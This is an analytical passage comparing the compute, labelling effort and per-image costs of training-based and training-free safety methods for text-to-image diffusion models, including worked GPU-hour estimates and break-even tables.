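Kumar and colleagues present steering partly as a way to save money, because developers don't have to train a safety classifier. A developer pays to make the reward, to compute it for every training image and to train the generator on it. Some safety systems also add a cost every time a user requests an image. Using phrases instead of a classifier mainly affects the cost of making the reward, but most of the computing goes into training the generator.

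### Making the reward

Eight phrases take minutes to write, and the text encoder turns them into a safety direction almost instantly. Labelled images take much longer. UnsafeBench, the test set for safety classifiers, has about 10,000 of them. If three people each spent ten seconds on every image, labelling a collection of that size would take about 83 hours. (The three people and ten seconds are assumptions.)

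Labelling also exposes people to harmful images. If half of the 10,000 images were harmful, each of the three labellers would see 5,000 harmful images. An embedding reward avoids nearly all of this exposure, which is a good reason to prefer it for gore or cruelty when no suitable classifier exists. Existing detectors can also label the training images, as they did for Han and Lee's safety probe, so that nobody has to view them.

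Whichever reward the developer chooses, people still need to check the finished generator, so they will see some harmful images. But a random sample of images that the detectors have passed should contain far fewer of them than a classifier's training set.

For nudity, using phrases instead of a trained classifier saves almost nothing, because both approaches can use public models whose labels someone else has already paid for. Vysotskyi and colleagues used a public detector as their reward without labelling any images or changing its weights. Kumar and colleagues used HPSv2, which is also public and was trained on about 16,000 choices by each of 50 contractors.

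An embedding reward saves work and data when no public classifier covers the harm. Vysotskyi and colleagues had to train a classifier, and set aside part of their data for it, before they could remove twenty kinds of object. With an embedding reward, they could have started from the objects' names.

Phrases are quick to write, but testing them can take a lot of compute. If every candidate steering strength needed its own training run, trying five values would take five times the compute of trying one. The longer phrase list that ruined the model's GenEval score also took a training run to evaluate. A developer could catch a bad direction earlier by using it to score labelled images, but would then need some of the labels that the method is supposed to make unnecessary.

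### The arithmetic of one training prompt

For each prompt, SafeDiffusion-R1 generates 16 images in 50 denoising steps. Each step runs the generator twice for classifier-free guidance:

16 images × 50 steps × 2 passes = 1,600 generator passes

The reward model scores only the 16 finished images. The update then revisits 40 of the 50 steps in each of three rounds. If it applies guidance as the sampling does, which it must do to reproduce the same probabilities, this adds

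16 images × 40 steps × 3 rounds × 2 passes = 3,840 forward passes

and a backward pass for each of them. A backward pass usually costs at least as much as a forward one, so a single prompt requires the equivalent of at least 9,280 generator passes for 16 reward scores.

Computing a reward score and running a generator pass take different amounts of computing, so these counts don't directly give the reward's share of the total. Measured running times allow a rough conversion. In *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models*, Tan, Cai and Asif (2026) ran a frozen CLIP model or a vision-language model at every denoising step of Stable Diffusion 1.4. On one RTX 6000 Ada GPU, an image took 4.01 seconds without either model, 6.70 seconds with CLIP and 10.32 seconds with InternVL2-8B, a vision-language model with about 8 billion parameters.

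Assuming 50 steps per image, a generator pass takes about 0.040 seconds. A check takes about 0.054 seconds with CLIP and 0.126 seconds with the vision-language model, which gives these shares for a prompt with 16 images:

| Reward model | Time for 16 scores | Share when only generating | Share including updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.9 seconds | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| 8B vision-language model | 2.0 seconds | 3.1% | 0.5% |

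These times are only a proxy for the number of operations. They include decoding an unfinished image and sometimes calculating a gradient, which scoring a finished image doesn't require. However, HPSv2 has a larger image encoder than the CLIP model that Tan and colleagues timed. A small classifier, such as a compact vision transformer, should need no more compute than CLIP, and a judge with 7 billion parameters should need about as much as the one in the table.

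The vision-language model is this fast only because it outputs a single "yes" or "no". Generating an explanation first would require another pass through the model for each word or word fragment. If this took five seconds per image, scoring the 16 images would take 80 seconds, which is longer than the 64 seconds needed to generate them but only about 18% of the total time including updates.

The reward's share of the generation stage also grows when generation gets faster. At 10 steps per training image, the number *Flow-GRPO* uses, CLIP would account for about 6% of that stage and the vision-language model for about 14%. For a generator that needs only one or two steps, a large judge could account for most of it.

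A critic can require much more compute than the reward it predicts. Vysotskyi and colleagues' critic decodes the unfinished image and runs a vision model on it at every step, so it makes 50 predictions for each reward score. Tan and colleagues' CLIP checks involve similar work and lengthened generation by two thirds. The extra compute comes from the training algorithm rather than the classifier. GRPO can use a classifier without a critic, and an embedding reward with a critic would need the same extra compute.

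### What the training runs used

| | SafeDiffusion-R1 | Vysotskyi and colleagues | Han and Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 8 AMD MI210 GPUs | 1 Nvidia H100 | 1 Nvidia A6000 |
| Reported amount of training | "72 GPU hours", 300 epochs | 2–5 hours, 100–250 epochs | 20,000 episodes |
| Trained part | 2.4 million parameters added to the generator | A small add-on to the generator, and a critic | A controller with 0.8 million parameters |

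Kumar and colleagues write that a run takes "approximately 72 GPU hours on 8 GPUs". Read literally, this means about nine hours of running time. If they meant 72 hours of running time, the total is about 576 GPU hours.

The paper also reports that evaluating the model on all 4,703 I2P prompts takes two hours on one MI210, or about 1.5 seconds per image, which helps to narrow this down. If an epoch means one batch of four prompts on each of the eight GPUs, 300 epochs cover 9,600 prompts, close to the roughly 9,000 in the training set. With 16 images per prompt, the run generates 153,600 images, which takes about 65 GPU hours. The updates take at least 4.8 times as long, so the total is at least 380 GPU hours, which fits 576 much better than 72.

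The same calculation gives about 95 GPU hours for groups of four, the other size given in the paper. The two ambiguities are therefore probably linked, since 72 GPU hours would fit groups of four and 576 would fit groups of 16. At an assumed $2 per GPU hour, the run would cost $144 or $1,152.

If training samples uniformly from the 7,100 harmless prompts and the 1,900 about nudity, nearly four fifths of the computing cost goes to the harmless prompts rather than to safety. A developer who wanted only the reduction in nudity could use fewer harmless prompts, but ordinary images might get worse.

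Vysotskyi and colleagues' runs are short mainly because they generate few images. Their settings imply 16 images per epoch, or 1,600 to 4,000 in a run, which is roughly 40 to 100 times fewer than SafeDiffusion-R1 generates with groups of 16. The reward has little to do with this difference. Even so, they say reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute and give this as their main reason for staying with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The compute required partly explains the lack of results on newer generators.

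Han and Lee save computing by leaving the generator unchanged. If a training episode takes as long as generating an image with the finished controller (2.05 seconds), 20,000 episodes take about 11 hours, not counting the final scoring and the updates. Each generator needs its own controller, so a developer has to repeat the training when moving to a new model.

The safety probe scores unfinished images so that the full detectors don't have to. With nine interventions in each episode, the detectors would otherwise score about 180,000 unfinished images, plus the 20,000 finished ones. If the detectors scored the probe's 5,000 training runs at the same nine points, full evaluations would fall from about 200,000 to 65,000. This saving matters more than it usually would with a small classifier, because Han and Lee's reward includes calls to an outside service.

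### When the policy changes

If a developer trains a generator against nudity and later decides to restrict graphic violence too, the generator has to be retrained, whether the reward needs new phrases or a new classifier. Retraining takes from a few GPU hours to several hundred.

When changes are frequent, retraining the generator may cost more than maintaining the reward. Phrases help most when a developer needs to respond quickly to a new kind of abuse and would otherwise need weeks of labelling.

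Loosening a policy can take as much work as tightening it. A developer who decides to allow classical nudes can't restore them by deleting a phrase, because the generator has already learned to avoid them. The safest approach is to return to the original weights and train again. Small add-ons make this easier because a developer can keep every earlier version. The one Kumar and colleagues trained takes up about 5 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. Training a separate add-on for each harm, as AlignGuard does, could also limit retraining to the harm whose rules have changed, though the developer would still need to test how the add-ons work together.

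### Using the signal without training

A developer can avoid retraining the generator by applying a frozen safety model during image generation. Tan and colleagues' method needs only a list of forbidden concepts and an existing CLIP or vision-language model. At each step, it estimates the finished image and calculates the probability that it shows a listed concept. If the probability exceeds 0.5, the method adds fresh noise and moves the developing image in the direction that lowers the safety model's score. Because the method reuses the generator's latest prediction, the gradient has to pass through the image decoder and the safety model but not through the generator.

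With CLIP, the score compares the image with 17 words related to nudity and with the names of 100 ordinary things, such as "apple" and "bed". For the forbidden words, the method calculates

L⁺ = log[(1/M) Σ exp(z_I · y_m / τ)]

Here M is the number of words, y_m is the embedding of the m-th word, and τ is a small constant learned during CLIP's training. The method subtracts the same quantity for the ordinary words and converts the difference to a probability. The exponential gives most of the weight to the closest match, so one strong match is enough to raise the score. SafeDiffusion-R1 instead averages its phrases, so a single match has less effect.

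Extending the list takes seconds, but it can make the check less sensitive. Suppose the list grows from 17 words to 170 and none of the new words matches a particular image. L⁺ then falls by ln 10, or about 2.3, because M is ten times larger. If the image's probability was 0.90, it drops to about 0.47, and the method no longer corrects the image. Separate lists for separate harms would avoid this. Tan and colleagues report that the method kept working when they extended a list from one celebrity to nine, perhaps because they had chosen people CLIP recognises easily.

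On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the results are strong for a method without training. For the MMA-Diffusion attack prompts, NudeNet found nudity in 95.2% of the original model's images, compared with 15.5% with CLIP steering and 11.5% with the vision-language model. FID on 30,000 COCO captions barely changed, rising from 20.50 to 20.73 and 21.11 respectively. On Stable Diffusion 3, CLIP steering also reduced nudity, but FID almost doubled, from 29.04 to 56.26. Tan and colleagues call this a slight degradation, which is hard to accept for an increase of that size.

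*Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a related method that adjusts the prompt's embedding during generation. It also applies a safety function to an estimate of the finished image, and it reportedly outperforms both trained and training-free alternatives. The embedding affects the image only through the generator, so if the method uses gradients to calculate its adjustments, those gradients must pass through the generator too. This could make each adjustment slower than one of Tan and colleagues' corrections.

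These methods add computation to every image, including harmless ones, because the system has to check each image to determine whether it needs correction. The vision-language model must also stay in memory alongside the generator. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up about 16 gigabytes, compared with under 2 for Stable Diffusion 1.4's denoising network.

Han and Lee's controller takes less compute to run, and the amount depends on how often it acts. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image takes 4.35 seconds when the controller acts at every step, 2.05 seconds at every fifth step (its normal setting), and 1.72 seconds at every sixth. The generator alone must take less than 1.72 seconds, so the normal setting adds at least 0.33 seconds, or 19%.

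On Stable Diffusion 3.0, Han and Lee chose to act at every fourth step, which takes 1.15 seconds per image and leaves 23% of images inappropriate. Acting at every third step takes 1.42 seconds but lowers that rate to 17% and improves FID from 16.31 to 14.48. Many developers would probably accept an extra 0.27 seconds per image for those improvements.

### When training the generator pays off

Training takes a lot of computing once, while steering adds a little to each image. Dividing the training time by the extra time per image gives the number of images at which the two use the same amount of computing. The table gives this number for both readings of SafeDiffusion-R1's budget. It also includes SAFREE and Safety-Guided Flow (SGF), which steers using a curated image collection.

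| Method | Extra time per image | Equal to 72 GPU hours | Equal to 576 GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, vision-language model | 6.31 seconds | 41,000 images | 329,000 images |
| Tan and colleagues, CLIP | 2.69 seconds | 96,000 images | 771,000 images |
| SAFREE | 1.31 seconds | 198,000 images | 1.6 million images |
| SGF | 0.05 seconds | 5.2 million images | 41 million images |

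These figures are rough because the training and the timing used different GPUs, and Tan and colleagues estimated SGF's time from the SGF paper. Even so, a busy service could make up the GPU time spent on training fairly quickly if the alternative were running a vision-language model at every step. If the alternative were SGF, this might take years, and the policy could change several times before then. However, SGF is less effective on the MMA-Diffusion prompts, where 29.7% of its images contain nudity.

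Response time matters as well as computing costs. A company that runs a generator on its own servers can use steering to respond to a new harm the same day, then train the generator later if the rule becomes permanent. Tan and colleagues suggest using feedback from frozen models for fine-tuning, to avoid computing it for every image.

For openly released weights, training is more useful than steering, provided the developer merges the safety add-on into the weights before release. If the add-on comes as a separate file, users can leave it out as easily as they can turn off steering. Weights that are already public, such as the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, remain available, so training helps most when the developer hasn't yet released the generator.
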